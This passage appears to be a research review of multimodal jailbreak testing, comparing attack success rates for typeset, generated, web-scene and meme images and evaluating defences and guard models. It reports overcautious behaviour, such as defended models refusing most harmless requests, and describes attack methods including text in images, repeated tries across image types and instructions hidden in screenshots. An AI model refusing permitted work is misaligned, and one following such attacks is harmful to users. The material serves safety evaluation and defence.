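| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 25% | 33% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest of the three, the blank background was the most effective. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding a picture raised the rate by 8 points. A typeset test could therefore overestimate the danger of captioned pictures for the first model and underestimate it for the second. The early finding also depended heavily on the model, since the typeset phrase beat the picture by 45 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

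Text below a picture is still easy to separate from it. In MM-SafetyBench++, the phrase is part of the scene, for instance on a signboard. GPT-5, like the five models in the earlier comparison, refused more harmful requests with these pictures. Its refusal rate rose from 86% to 100% for illegal activity, from 75% to 100% for fraud and from 43% to 73% for sexual content.

The benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one in a similar setting, so it can test whether text in an image simply makes a model refuse more requests of any kind. Averaged over the six scenarios, GPT-4o mini answered 89% of the harmless requests when the pictures had no text and 94% when they did. It also answered fewer of the harmful requests when the pictures had text, which suggests that the text helped it tell the two apart.

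MM-SafetyBench++ has no version with text on a blank background, so it cannot be used to compare the danger of a signboard with that of a typeset image of the same phrase. Its signs are also generated and carry only a short phrase. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images may lack the noise and cultural cues of natural ones. A screenshot or form would add another difficulty, since most of its words may be unrelated to the request.

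### Web images in SceneSafetyBench

*Scenes as an Attack Surface* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies scenes using images from the web. Its test set, SceneSafetyBench, contains 400 image-question pairs in eight categories of harm. The researchers took harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, added some written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and searched the web for pictures of what each question involved. They then rewrote the questions to rely on what the pictures showed and reviewed the pairs by hand. For variety, they had GPT Image 2 turn some pictures into pencil sketches or pixel art, so not all of the images are natural.

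The team also ran FigStep's typeset images on the same nine models. In both tests, an input counted as a success if any of three tries worked, and the same judge scored the answers.

| Attack success rate | FigStep (typeset) | SceneSafetyBench (web scenes, some restyled) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 31% |
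| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 40% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 92% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 45% | 94% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 72% | 92% |
| Average | 36% | 64% |

Typeset images still work against some models released well after FigStep. Their success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B is higher than in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the three tries per input could explain the difference.

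Eight of the nine models failed more often on the scenes than on the typeset text. But the two sets contain different questions, and those for the scenes were written to fit the pictures, so the result does not show that typeset tests underestimate the danger of real images in general. The mix of topics also has a large effect. Malware accounts for 110 of the 400 pairs in SceneSafetyBench but about two thirds of GPT-5.6 Luna's failures. The model failed on 82% of the malware pairs and on at most 26% in any other category.

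In a smaller experiment on 50 of the pairs, Wu and colleagues kept the rewritten question the same and varied only the image. They tested the question alone, with a generated picture of one relevant object, with a generated picture of several objects, and with the original scene. Qwen3-VL-8B's attack success rate was 0% with the question alone, 40% with one object, 66% with several objects, and 76% with the original scene. LLaVA-1.5-13B's rate was 44% with the question alone and between 86% and 88% with each of the three images.

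The last step, from several objects to the scene, changed both where the image came from and how its contents fit together. It added 10 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, which could be chance with 50 pairs (p = 0.27), and nothing for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The generated pictures had already produced most of the increase. The evidence about documents is even less direct, because the results do not separate scenes with writing from scenes without it.

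### When the words belong to someone else

Someone might photograph a threatening letter and ask a model what to do about it. The image contains harmful words, but the request is reasonable. A model that has learned to refuse typeset jailbreaks might refuse this request too.

In one condition of their experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this situation by pairing images of harmful text with unrelated, harmless questions from Dolly-15k, a collection of ordinary instructions. Without an image, the ten models refused about 3% of these questions on average. With the harmful text, they refused 29%, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.5-9B to 60% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Pictures of harmful things raised the average refusal rate less, to 18%.

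Some of this caution would score well on a typeset jailbreak test, although here it leaves people with harmless questions without help. The rates may not apply to the threatening letter, because the questions in the experiment were unrelated to the text in the image. A question about the letter would explain to the model why the harmful words are there.

A model can also trust someone else's text too much. Lee, Yoon and Kim tested whether a passage is more convincing as an image. They asked each of 13 models a factual question five times and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. Then they added a passage that contradicted the answer, either typed or as an image of the same words, and counted how often all three of the model's new answers followed the passage. With I as that rate for images and T as the rate for typed text, their measure is

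G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T).

On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than typed text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for images, and on one dataset it followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it was an image. The two LLaVA models followed typed text more often, and GPT-4o's preference changed with the dataset. When a typed passage and an image supported different answers, changing their order reversed the average preference of eight models on one dataset and six on the other.

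If the same holds for real documents, a forged letter might mislead some models more easily as a photograph than as typed text. But this study used clean renderings of factual passages, so the effect of a letterhead or a poor scan is unknown. Accepting a false statement is also different from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak test would not normally count it as a success.

*MMJailBench* notes that earlier research on indirect prompt injection showed that outside documents can bring malicious instructions into a model's input. A model that operates a computer is especially exposed because it works from screenshots of pages that other people wrote and can act on what it reads. The harmful instruction may look ordinary, such as a line on a web page telling the model to forward a file. A model that refuses every typeset request for help with fraud could still follow that line, because it doesn't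 resemble the requests the model learned to refuse.

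## Whether defences and image classifiers transfer between generated and natural images

A developer whose model fails a jailbreak test can add a defence, such as extra safety training, a warning in the prompt or a classifier that screens uploads. Researchers usually test a defence on the same kind of image that exposed the weakness. If those images share a distinctive look, the defence may respond to that look instead of the danger and fail on a user's photograph.

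### How a filter can pass a test without detecting harm

Suppose a test pairs 1,000 harmful requests with Stable Diffusion pictures and 1,000 harmless questions with photographs. A filter that detects only the traces left by image generators, and blocks every picture that has them, would block the harmful requests and allow the harmless questions without recognising what any of the pictures show.

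| Images in the test | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful generated, harmless photographed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All photographed | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| All generated | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The filter looks perfect on the first test but is useless on photographs. This is the shortcut problem, in which a score can reflect how an image was made rather than what it means.

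A partial imbalance is enough to cause it. Let *a* be the share of harmful items with generated images and *b* the share of harmless items with generated images. If a filter detects generated images perfectly and nothing else, its average accuracy on the two groups is

(1 + a − b) / 2.

With shares of 80% and 30%, it scores 75%. Adding photographs to a test therefore removes the shortcut only if both groups get the same proportion of them.

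Jailbreak test sets such as MM-SafetyBench contain no harmless requests, so researchers often check that a defence leaves a model useful by running general benchmarks such as TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Zhang, He and colleagues object that those questions have nothing to do with safety. The images also differ, so a defence that refused every request with a generated or typeset image could do well on both kinds of test.

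### An audit of six benchmarks

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) looked for shortcuts in tests of situational safety, which ask whether an activity is safe in the scene shown. For example, asking about camera settings for photographing moving trains is harmless if the user is standing above a rail yard but dangerous if they are standing on the track. Like jailbreak tests, these tests compare a model's judgement with a label of "safe" or "unsafe".

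In their audit, Barrios and Barrios tried to predict the labels without using the scene. One method used only the image file's width, height, shape, size in bytes, JPEG quality and format. A simpler rule used only the length of the longest side. They also gave 14 open models the request without the image, and checked whether the part of the benchmark an item came from determined its label.

The table gives the accuracy of the best size rule and the AUROC of the other two methods. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

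| Benchmark | Image size alone (accuracy) | All file properties (AUROC) | Request alone, best model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 82.3% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MSSBench embodied | 51.3% | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| VSCBench | 51.3% | Not measured (accuracy 53.2%) | 0.50 |
| ASIMOV | 52.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| MOSSBench with SIUO | 58.2% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| HoliSafe | 56.1% | 0.58 | 0.91 |

MSSBench chat was the only test whose labels could be predicted from the image files. A rule that labels an image unsafe if either side is longer than 640 pixels, and safe otherwise, was right for 988 of 1,200 items (82.3%). Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 88.4%. The rule works because the safe images came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones came from web searches. Both groups are natural images, so a test can contain shortcuts even if it leaves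 out generated images.

In the other sets, the cues came from how the sets were designed. MOSSBench has 300 ordinary items, all safe, and 244 contrasting items, all unsafe. Every SIUO item is also unsafe, so a model that recognises an item's source can predict its label. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe versions of a pair share one image, and seven of the 14 models ranked the items better without the image.

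A test can contain a shortcut that models don't use. When Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench chat image to the same square, the AUROC of the two best open models fell only from 0.859 to 0.846 and from 0.860 to 0.853. Five of the commercial models also showed no clear loss of accuracy on the 212 items where image size predicts the wrong label. None of these models had been trained on the benchmark for the audit. A classifier trained on such data would be more likely to use the shortcut, because training reinforces any cue that predicts the label.

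The audit's cues do not include whether a camera or a generator made the picture. The nearest check used pixel statistics, such as noise, sharpness and edge density. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs of scenes from MSSBench chat on which the size rule does no better than chance, and the pixel statistics did not clearly predict the labels there either. The two sources may still differ in photographic style. The same method would suit a benchmark that mixes photographs with generated pictures, since a classifier that uses only pixel statistics should perform at chance if the two groups are balanced.

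### From UnsafeBench to SafeAtlas-VL

Those statistics did differ between real and generated images in an earlier study, *UnsafeBench* (2024), which tested image safety classifiers, including three vision-language models, on 10,000 human-labelled images. The real images came from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and the generated ones from Lexica, a gallery where people share pictures made with models such as Stable Diffusion.

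The generated images were noisier and more complex. The two groups also separated when the team plotted their image-encoder embeddings. A classifier trained on one group could therefore perform differently on the other. The difference might come from subject matter, because people who share pictures on Lexica choose different subjects from those found on the web at large. The generated images also came from an earlier generation of models, and newer generators may leave different traces.

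Developers can reduce the risk by training on both kinds of image. *SafeAtlas-VL* started with 211.4 million web images and 26.8 million generated ones (11% of the total). The team used generated images to cover harmful scenes that are rare on the web, and drew them from seven generators so that no single style would dominate. After filtering, 746,895 different images remained. They appear in 1.5 million training items, in which a model judges an image, a request about it or an answer to that request.

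Using several generators makes it harder to rely on the traces of any one, but traces they share could still predict the label. The team took many of its prompts from collections of risky prompts and rewrote others to make them "safety-sensitive". If generated images make up a larger share of the unsafe images than of the safe ones, the training data has the same kind of imbalance as the worked example. The 11% figure describes the pool before filtering and does not show whether this is the case.

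The web images may also differ from what people upload. The team excluded pictures flagged for identifiable faces, visible watermarks or privacy concerns, which would rule out many personal photographs and identity cards. It then kept images that closely matched one of about 8,480 written descriptions of risky scenes, which favours pictures whose meaning is easy to put into words.

The team trained three guard models on this data. A guard model is a classifier that checks another model's inputs or answers. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items that a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

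| F1 score for unsafe items | VLGuard | LLaVAGuard test set | HarmImageTest | Average of seven multimodal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 94.1% | 71.7% | 68.4% | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 89.1% | 66.5% | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| LLaVAGuard-v1.2-7B | 36.7% | 75.6% | 65.7% | 56.4% |
| LLaVAShield-7B | 88.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 68.6% |

These results give one score per test set and do not separate photographs from generated pictures. They do show that a guard can transfer badly even between two sets of existing images. LLaVAGuard was the best of these four on its own test set, but it scored less than half as high on VLGuard. Part of the drop probably comes from the difference in task, because the LLaVAGuard data has labels only for images, while VLGuard also covers requests.

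SafeAtlas Guard-8B did better across the sets, partly because the team set the risk score at which it flags an item as unsafe separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's own validation data where it existed. A developer has no labelled data for new uploads. Barrios and Barrios tried setting the cut-off without labels, at the average score of a batch of items. When half the scenes in MSSBench chat were unsafe, this typically recovered 66% of the accuracy that the best cut-off could add, but only 31% when one in ten was unsafe. Harmful inputs are presumably rarer still in ordinary use, so a guard could lose accuracy after release even if the style of the images stayed the same.

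On the team's own held-out items, the 8B guard scored 95.4% for requests, 93.2% for answers and only 73.5% for images judged by themselves. A difference in style would matter most for these images, because the guard has no text to rely on. But the held-out items come from the same pipeline as the training data, so a shortcut learned in training would also work on them. The records of which generator made each image would allow a comparison by origin.

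### Defences on the redrawn MM-SafetyBench images

Zhang, He and colleagues tested four defences that need no extra training, on the original MM-SafetyBench and on their redrawn version, MM-SafetyBench++:

- ECSO turns an image that seems unsafe into a text description, so that the language model's own refusals apply.
- FigStep's defence is a system prompt that tells the model to check text for harm first.
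- AdaShield is a prompt that tells the model to examine both the image and the instruction thoroughly.
- EchoSafe, the team's own method, has the model write a short safety lesson after each answer and retrieves the most relevant lessons for the next request.

The team writes that recent defences reduce attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench to almost zero. In its own tests, only two of the four defences, AdaShield and EchoSafe, did so. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are below, with the rates for the redrawn images averaged over their six scenarios.

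| Defence on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attack success, original pictures | Harmful requests refused, redrawn pictures | Harmful requests refused, redrawn with text in the scene | Harmless requests answered, redrawn pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 21% | 28% | 100% |
| ECSO | 20.8% | 27% | 46% | 100% |
| FigStep's defence | 9.4% | 45% | 67% | 99% |
| AdaShield | 0.1% | 76% | 84% | 69% |
| EchoSafe | 0.0% | 84% | 97% | 93% |

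With AdaShield, almost no attacks succeeded on the original images, but the model failed to refuse 24% of the harmful requests with the redrawn ones. The defence seems fitted to the original images. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because the second counts every failure to refuse, including answers that may be harmless.

Assuming that the published 41% is for this model, about half of the answers that were not refusals were harmful when there was no defence (41% of requests out of 79%). If the same held for the 24% of requests that got past AdaShield, the attack success rate would be roughly 12%, up from 0.1%. AdaShield may also make the remaining answers safer, which would make the true rate lower.

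Another weakness is that a defence can stop a model from answering harmless requests. With AdaShield, LLaVA-NeXT-7B refused 94% of the harmful requests but answered only 18% of the harmless requests paired with them, such as one about reducing a tax bill legally instead of evading tax. Qwen-Image generated the images for both groups, so a defence could not use traces of generation to tell them apart.

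With AdaShield, the same model still scored 64% on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, compared with 68% without it. Its TextVQA score fell from 61% to 54%. The defence thus blocked most harmless requests with generated pictures but did not block most ordinary questions. It could have been reacting to the look of the pictures or to sensitive topics, since the harmless requests also concern tax, weapons and hacking. Pairing the same requests with photographs would show which explanation is correct.

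Better evidence of fitting to one style comes from the original benchmark, where the questions stay the same and only the image type changes. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, two defences worked much better against typeset text alone than against the same text below a picture:

| Attack success rate, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Picture only | Typeset phrase only | Picture with typeset phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21% | 66% | 58% |
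| FigStep's defence | 15% | 6% | 39% |
| ECSO | 23% | 16% | 42% |

FigStep's defence removed 91% of successful jailbreaks with typeset text alone, but only a third when a picture accompanied the text. A test using only plain typeset images would have made the defence look far more effective than it was. The difference depends on the model, since on Qwen2.5-VL-7B the defence removed about half of the successful jailbreaks in both conditions.

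EchoSafe's results need a different caution because the defence adapts during the test. Its memory starts empty for each category of harm and grows with every item. All the requests in the original MM-SafetyBench are harmful, so the memory can fill up with warnings that apply to every later request, whereas a user's requests are more varied. MM-SafetyBench++ is a fairer test in this respect because it includes harmless requests, and EchoSafe still answered 93% of them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

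These comparisons show that a low attack success rate on one set of generated images may not carry over to another. They don't measure how much protection remains on photographs, because the second set also came from an image generator, though a different one. The new images were also made from more detailed descriptions, so a defence may have done worse because of their content rather than their appearance.

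### Defences on photographs

The same study did test the defences on natural images, in MSSBench chat and SIUO. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Defence on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MSSBench chat, safe scenes | MSSBench chat, unsafe scenes | MSSBench chat, average | SIUO, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| ECSO | 96% | 10% | 53% | 32% |
| FigStep's defence | 95% | 10% | 52% | 38% |
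| AdaShield | 18% | 92% | 55% | 38% |
| EchoSafe | 66% | 82% | 74% | 58% |

AdaShield also made the model more cautious with photographs, but it did not make the model better at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones. The model went from treating nearly every scene as safe to treating nearly every scene as unsafe, and its average score stayed the same.

EchoSafe improved the average by 19 points, though some of that gain could come from the shortcut in MSSBench chat. EchoSafe chooses lessons partly by how similar the images are, and the safe and unsafe photographs come from different sources. It might therefore tend to retrieve a lesson from one COCO photograph when given another COCO photograph, and the COCO photographs are all safe. The 88 pairs that Barrios and Barrios selected would be a stricter test, although the images in those pairs could still differ in style.

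With EchoSafe, 42% of the answers on SIUO were still unsafe, while the attack success rate on the original MM-SafetyBench pictures was almost zero. SIUO's use of photographs may not explain this difference, because its pictures and text are also harmless on their own, so a defence that looks for an openly harmful request or image would not detect either.

The effects of safety training can carry over from natural images to generated ones, though not always usefully. Zhang, He and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after two forms of safety training with VLGuard's existing images. Both versions refused every harmful request with the redrawn pictures, but they did so because they refused almost everything, answering only 2% and 3% of the harmless requests.

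In MIS, by contrast, most of the models that Ding and colleagues gave extra safety training failed about as often on web images as on generated ones.

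## How to estimate and test whether a result carries over

A benchmark gives a model's failure rate on the images in that benchmark. To estimate the rate for another mix, such as the images that users upload, researchers can weight the rate for each type of image by how common that type is in that mix. The arithmetic is easy, but finding out which images people send and how often a model fails on each type is much harder.

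### Weighting each type of image by its share

If harmful requests come with several types of image, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ wₖ · rₖ,

where wₖ is the share of harmful requests that come with images of type k, and rₖ is the model's failure rate on that type. The shares add up to 1. A benchmark that reports one average uses the same formula, with whatever shares its designers chose.

The results for MemeSafetyBench show what the wrong shares can do, because Lee and colleagues measured harmful response rates both for memes and for the three artificial image types from MM-SafetyBench. For the average of their five models, a benchmark with equal numbers of typeset images, generated images and generated images plus text would report

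(48.29 + 51.17 + 54.20) / 3 ≈ 51.2%.

If the people who make harmful requests sent only memes, the true rate would be 59.0%, and the benchmark would hide almost 8 points of vulnerability. When the model described the image before it received the request, the gap was smaller. For single models, the error can be larger or go the other way:

| Harmful response rate | Equal mix of the three artificial types | Memes only | Error of the artificial mix, in points |
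|---|---|---|---|
| Five-model average, request and image together | 51.2% | 59.0% | −7.7 |
| Five-model average, request after a description | 43.8% | 47.0% | −3.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, request and image together | 33.3% | 45.1% | −11.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, request after a description | 66.0% | 62.8% | +3.1 |

Wrong shares can cause only a limited error, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it. When the request and the image arrived together, the five-model averages ranged from 48.3% for typeset images to 59.0% for memes. Any mix of the four types would fall within that range, so even the worst choice of shares would be wrong by less than 11 points.

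These rates apply only to harmful requests, which are presumably a small part of what users send. If one image request in 1,000 is harmful, a million image requests would lead to about 512 harmful answers at a rate of 51.2% and about 590 at 59.0%. If two in 1,000 were harmful, both numbers would double. So when a developer estimates how many harmful answers a model gives, a wrong guess about the share of harmful requests can cause a much larger error than a wrong guess about the images.

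### Types of image that the test left out

Reweighting works only for types of image with a measured failure rate. Let u be the share of harmful requests that come with untested types, and R₀ the rate on the tested ones in their correct proportions. The overall rate could then be anywhere between

(1 − u) · R₀ and (1 − u) · R₀ + u.

With R₀ at 51.2% and untested types making up 10% of harmful requests, the overall rate lies between 46.1% and 56.1%. If untested types make up 60%, the rate lies between 20.5% and 80.5%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

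To narrow the range, researchers have to assume that the model responds to an untested image type as it does to a tested one. Typeset text is the obvious substitute for scanned documents, but existing comparisons do not show that the two have similar rates.

The requests cause a similar problem, since people ask different things about different images. A meme may come with a request for a cruel joke, and a photographed letter with a request to alter the date. The failure rate for memes with requests for hate speech is a poor guide to the rate for documents, or even other memes, with requests about fraud. A full calculation would use a share and a failure rate for every combination of image type and request type. With five types of image and ten types of request, that means 50 of each.

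### What people send to models

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public collection of conversations about images. It contains 230,000 conversations held between February and September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people can use AI models for free and compare their answers. Most of the questions required the model to read text in the image, and many of the images were homework problems or diagrams. People also asked about code, paintings, places and jokes, including memes.

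Pages of homework, diagrams and screenshots of code are common in VisionArena but almost absent from jailbreak tests. If harmful requests come with similar images, the untested share u is large.

However, the collection does not provide the shares for the formula. Its categories describe the task, and one image can belong to several. A request to solve an equation counts as homework whether the user uploaded a photograph of a worksheet or a screenshot. Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned the categories, and on a sample of 1,000 conversations it missed 23% of the text-reading questions that a larger Gemini model identified, so a count based on its labels would probably be too low.

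Several steps in the collection of the data also changed the mix of images:

- The website offered a button that supplied a random picture from five existing datasets, and about 15% of the conversations in the main set of 200,000 use one of those pictures.
- Filters ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content.
- Before the release, the researchers removed images with human faces or identifying details. This would exclude most personal photographs and identity documents.
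- Judging by their languages and questions, most users probably worked in science or technology. Medical images and requests from people who need help seeing are rare.

The filters matter most here because they removed many harmful requests, which are what the shares in the formula describe. Chou and colleagues did not moderate the text that users sent to open models in direct chats, so some harmful requests may remain in that part of the data. Researchers could sort the images sent with those requests by hand into photographs, screenshots, documents and memes. The resulting estimate would be imperfect but based on actual uploads.

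An earlier collection gives a different impression of what people upload. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gathered more than 20,000 conversations on a similar website and used GPT-4V to sort images by subject in the chats where users voted for the better answer. Entertainment was the most common subject, mostly games, films and television, followed by urban scenes, expert material and people. An "entertainment" image could be a meme, a film still or a screenshot of a game, so these categories can't supply the shares either. Chou and colleagues found more programming, handwriting and diagrams in their data than in WildVision, which had many duplicate prompts. A share taken from either website could be wrong for a commercial assistant.

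VisionArena and WildVision help show how often people talk to a model about an image before they ask for something, a question Lee and colleagues left open. Conversations in the main VisionArena set average 1.5 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at most about half can have a second. WildVision chats with votes average 1.34 turns, so at most about a third can have a second. If harmful conversations are about as long as the others, the results for a request and image sent together should therefore get at least half of the weight.

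With equal weights, the rate for memes is (58.95 + 47.00) / 2, or about 53.0%, which is less than 2 points above the 51.2% for artificial images in a single turn. In a single-turn benchmark of artificial images, the errors from using the wrong images and the wrong conversation length would therefore largely cancel. But people visit these websites partly to try out models, and they may have longer conversations with an assistant they use every day.

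### Adversaries choose the image that works

An average over image types suits ordinary users, who upload whatever they have at hand. An adversary can learn which type works best on a model and use only that. The relevant figure is then the highest of the rates,

max(r₁, r₂, …),

and the shares no longer matter. In Lee and colleagues' single-turn comparison, memes had the highest rate or tied for it on all five models, so this figure averages 59.0%. After a description, the best type differed from model to model. An adversary who always picked the best one would have had an average rate of 48.3%, compared with 44.6% for someone who picked among the four types at random. But such an adversary would not ask for a description first, because it lowers the rate.

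Even the highest rate underestimates an adversary who tries several images with the same request. Consider a model with the four average rates from the single-turn comparison. If success with one type were independent of success with the others, the chance that at least one image worked would be

1 − (0.517 × 0.488 × 0.458 × 0.411) ≈ 95%.

The true figure is probably lower, because a request that a model refuses with one image is more likely to fail with the next. If the same requests succeeded with every image, trying all four images would still succeed on only 59% of requests. The true figure could be calculated from the results for each request, but the published averages only place it between 59% and 100%.

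Leaving out a type of image can make the estimate for ordinary users too high or too low, but it can only make the estimate for adversaries too low, because that estimate is a maximum over image types and adding a type cannot lower it. A low maximum over generated and typeset images therefore does not show that a model is safe from someone willing to try a screenshot.

Data on which images adversaries prefer would help developers decide what to test first. Collections such as VisionArena are a poor source because they are filtered. Threat reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have detected, are a better source, but any count in them would cover only the people the developer caught. If a company's filters detect typeset text more reliably than altered documents, typeset text will seem more popular with adversaries than it is.

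### The images in developers' own tests

Developers can see what their users upload, and they base some safety tests on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on its flagship model, includes results on conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. Although these tests draw on real use, they are stress tests. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

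For images, OpenAI reused a set it had introduced with ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product. The set contains forbidden requests that combine text and images, and the score is the share of safe answers. That description could apply to photographs, memes, generated pictures or typeset text. Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

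The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results by topic and by setting. For example, the model gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than Claude Opus 5 did, mainly on illegal substances. Opus 5.5 accepts images as well as text, so a breakdown by type of image would be just as useful. Outsiders could then weight the results by their own share of each image type.

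An average success rate can obscure large differences between types of task. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a page of model summaries, how well another of its models, Claude Haiku 5.5, resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in emails, web pages and other outside material. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time overall, but the rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tasks with other software tools and 24.4% for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen.

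If the 7.1% is a plain average over the test cases, the weighted formula gives the share of screen tasks, s. At one extreme, all the other cases were tool tasks, and

24.4s + 4.0(1 − s) = 7.1,

which makes s about 15%. At the other extreme, they were all coding tasks, and s is about 29%. A company that used the model only for screen tasks would face a rate more than three times the published average. Hidden instructions are a different problem from a user's own harmful request, so the 24.4% is not an estimate for jailbreaks with screenshots.

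OpenAI's text tests suggest a way to check whether safety training carries over. Half of the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacker model that the company had kept out of the training data. A developer could do the same with images by training a model on harmful requests with memes and generated pictures while holding back screenshots. If the training reduced failures on memes much more than on screenshots, the model would have learned something specific to the images in training.

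OpenAI also reports a worst-case score for longer text conversations. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks, so the score falls as n rises. If the same rule were applied to images, a request would count as a failure if the attack succeeded with any image type. This would measure the risk from an adversary who keeps trying, which neither the average rate nor the highest rate for a single image type does.

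### A matched comparison of photographs and generated images

A different test would show whether the origin of an image matters by itself. It would run each harmful request with a photograph, with a generated image of the same content, with a typeset version and without an image. The typed request would be the same every time and complete without the image, so it would still be clear what the user wants if the model misread the image.

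| What comes with the request | What a comparison with the photograph measures |
|---|---|
| A photograph, for instance of a signed letter on a desk | – |
| A generated image with the same objects, arrangement and legible words | The effect of origin |
| A typeset sentence that describes the scene | The effect of showing the scene instead of stating it |
| No image | The effect of adding an image at all, together with what it shows |

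Starting from photographs makes sense because it is easier to imitate a photograph with a generator than to find one that matches a generated picture. People unaware of the test's purpose could then check that each photograph and its imitation show the same things. Photographs already in circulation may be in a model's training data, so researchers could take some new ones to see whether that affects the result. The law rules out this approach for some harmful subjects.

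Researchers need to resize all the images to the same width and height, save them in the same format at the same quality, and delete their metadata. To check the result, they could train a simple classifier to tell photographs from generated images by file properties alone, as in the audit by Barrios and Barrios. If it does better than chance, some difference in processing remains. The researchers should keep the fine texture that a generator leaves in an image, since it is part of what the test measures.

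The researchers also have to ask the model to describe each image, to confirm that it understands both. They should do this in a separate conversation, because describing an image first can change how the model answers the request. If the model describes the photograph as a signed letter and the generated image as a menu, the researchers would leave that pair out of the main comparison but still report how many pairs they left out.

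The judge should see the request and the answer but not the image, so that the look of the picture cannot influence the verdict. A model can answer the same input differently on different tries, so sending each photograph twice would show how often the verdict changes by chance. Using two or three generators would show whether a difference applies to generated images in general or only to one generator's style.

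### How many pairs a test needs

When each request is tested with both a photograph and a generated image, the model may give a harmful answer with both images, with neither, with only the photograph, or with only the generated image. Pairs in which exactly one image draws a harmful answer are called discordant, and only these pairs contribute to the difference between the two rates of harmful answers.

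Let p be the share of discordant pairs, d the true difference between the two rates and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the measured difference is about √(p/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Since 2.8² is 7.84, the test needs about

n = 7.84 · p / d²

pairs. For a difference of 8 points with 20% of the pairs discordant, this gives 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.08² = 245. In such a test the model would fail with only the generated image on about 34 requests and with only the photograph on about 15, or the other way round.

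| Discordant pairs | Difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 points | 245 |
| 20% | 5 points | About 630 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,960 |

The first two differences are about as large as the average gaps in MIS and in the meme comparison. The natural subset in MIS has only 100 requests. With that many requests and 20% of the pairs discordant, a test on a single model can reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points or more.

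Pairing greatly reduces the number of answers to judge. If the researchers used different requests for the photographs and the generated images, and the model failed on about half of them, they would need about 613 requests in each group to detect an 8-point difference. They would then have 1,226 answers to judge, compared with 490 with pairing.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they are not if several requests share a picture. NatureMMJail, for example, has ten requests for each of its 250 images. With m requests per image and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of pairs has to rise by a factor of

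1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

If each image is used with ten requests and results from the same image have a correlation of 0.1, the test would need about 466 pairs instead of 245. It would need only 47 different photographs, though, so reusing pictures can still be worthwhile when suitable ones are scarce.

Matched images may also be hard to make. In SafetyPairs, about one edited picture in five passed the checks. At that rate, researchers would have to generate more than 1,200 images to get 245 good matches, and almost 10,000 to get 1,960.

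A test that finds no difference is informative only if it is large enough. With 245 pairs, of which 20% are discordant, the margin of error is about 5.6 points either way. A measured difference of zero would then rule out a large effect of origin but not one of 4 or 5 points. A developer who wants to replace photographs with generated images should first decide how large an error is acceptable, then test enough pairs to bring the margin below it.

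Tests need to be largest for models that rarely fail. GPT-5's attack success rate in *MMJailBench* ranged from 1.7% to 2.5% depending on the type of relevant image. If photographs and generated images had those two rates, and the model never failed on both versions of a request, 4.2% of the pairs would be discordant and the test would need more than 5,000 pairs to detect the 0.8-point difference.
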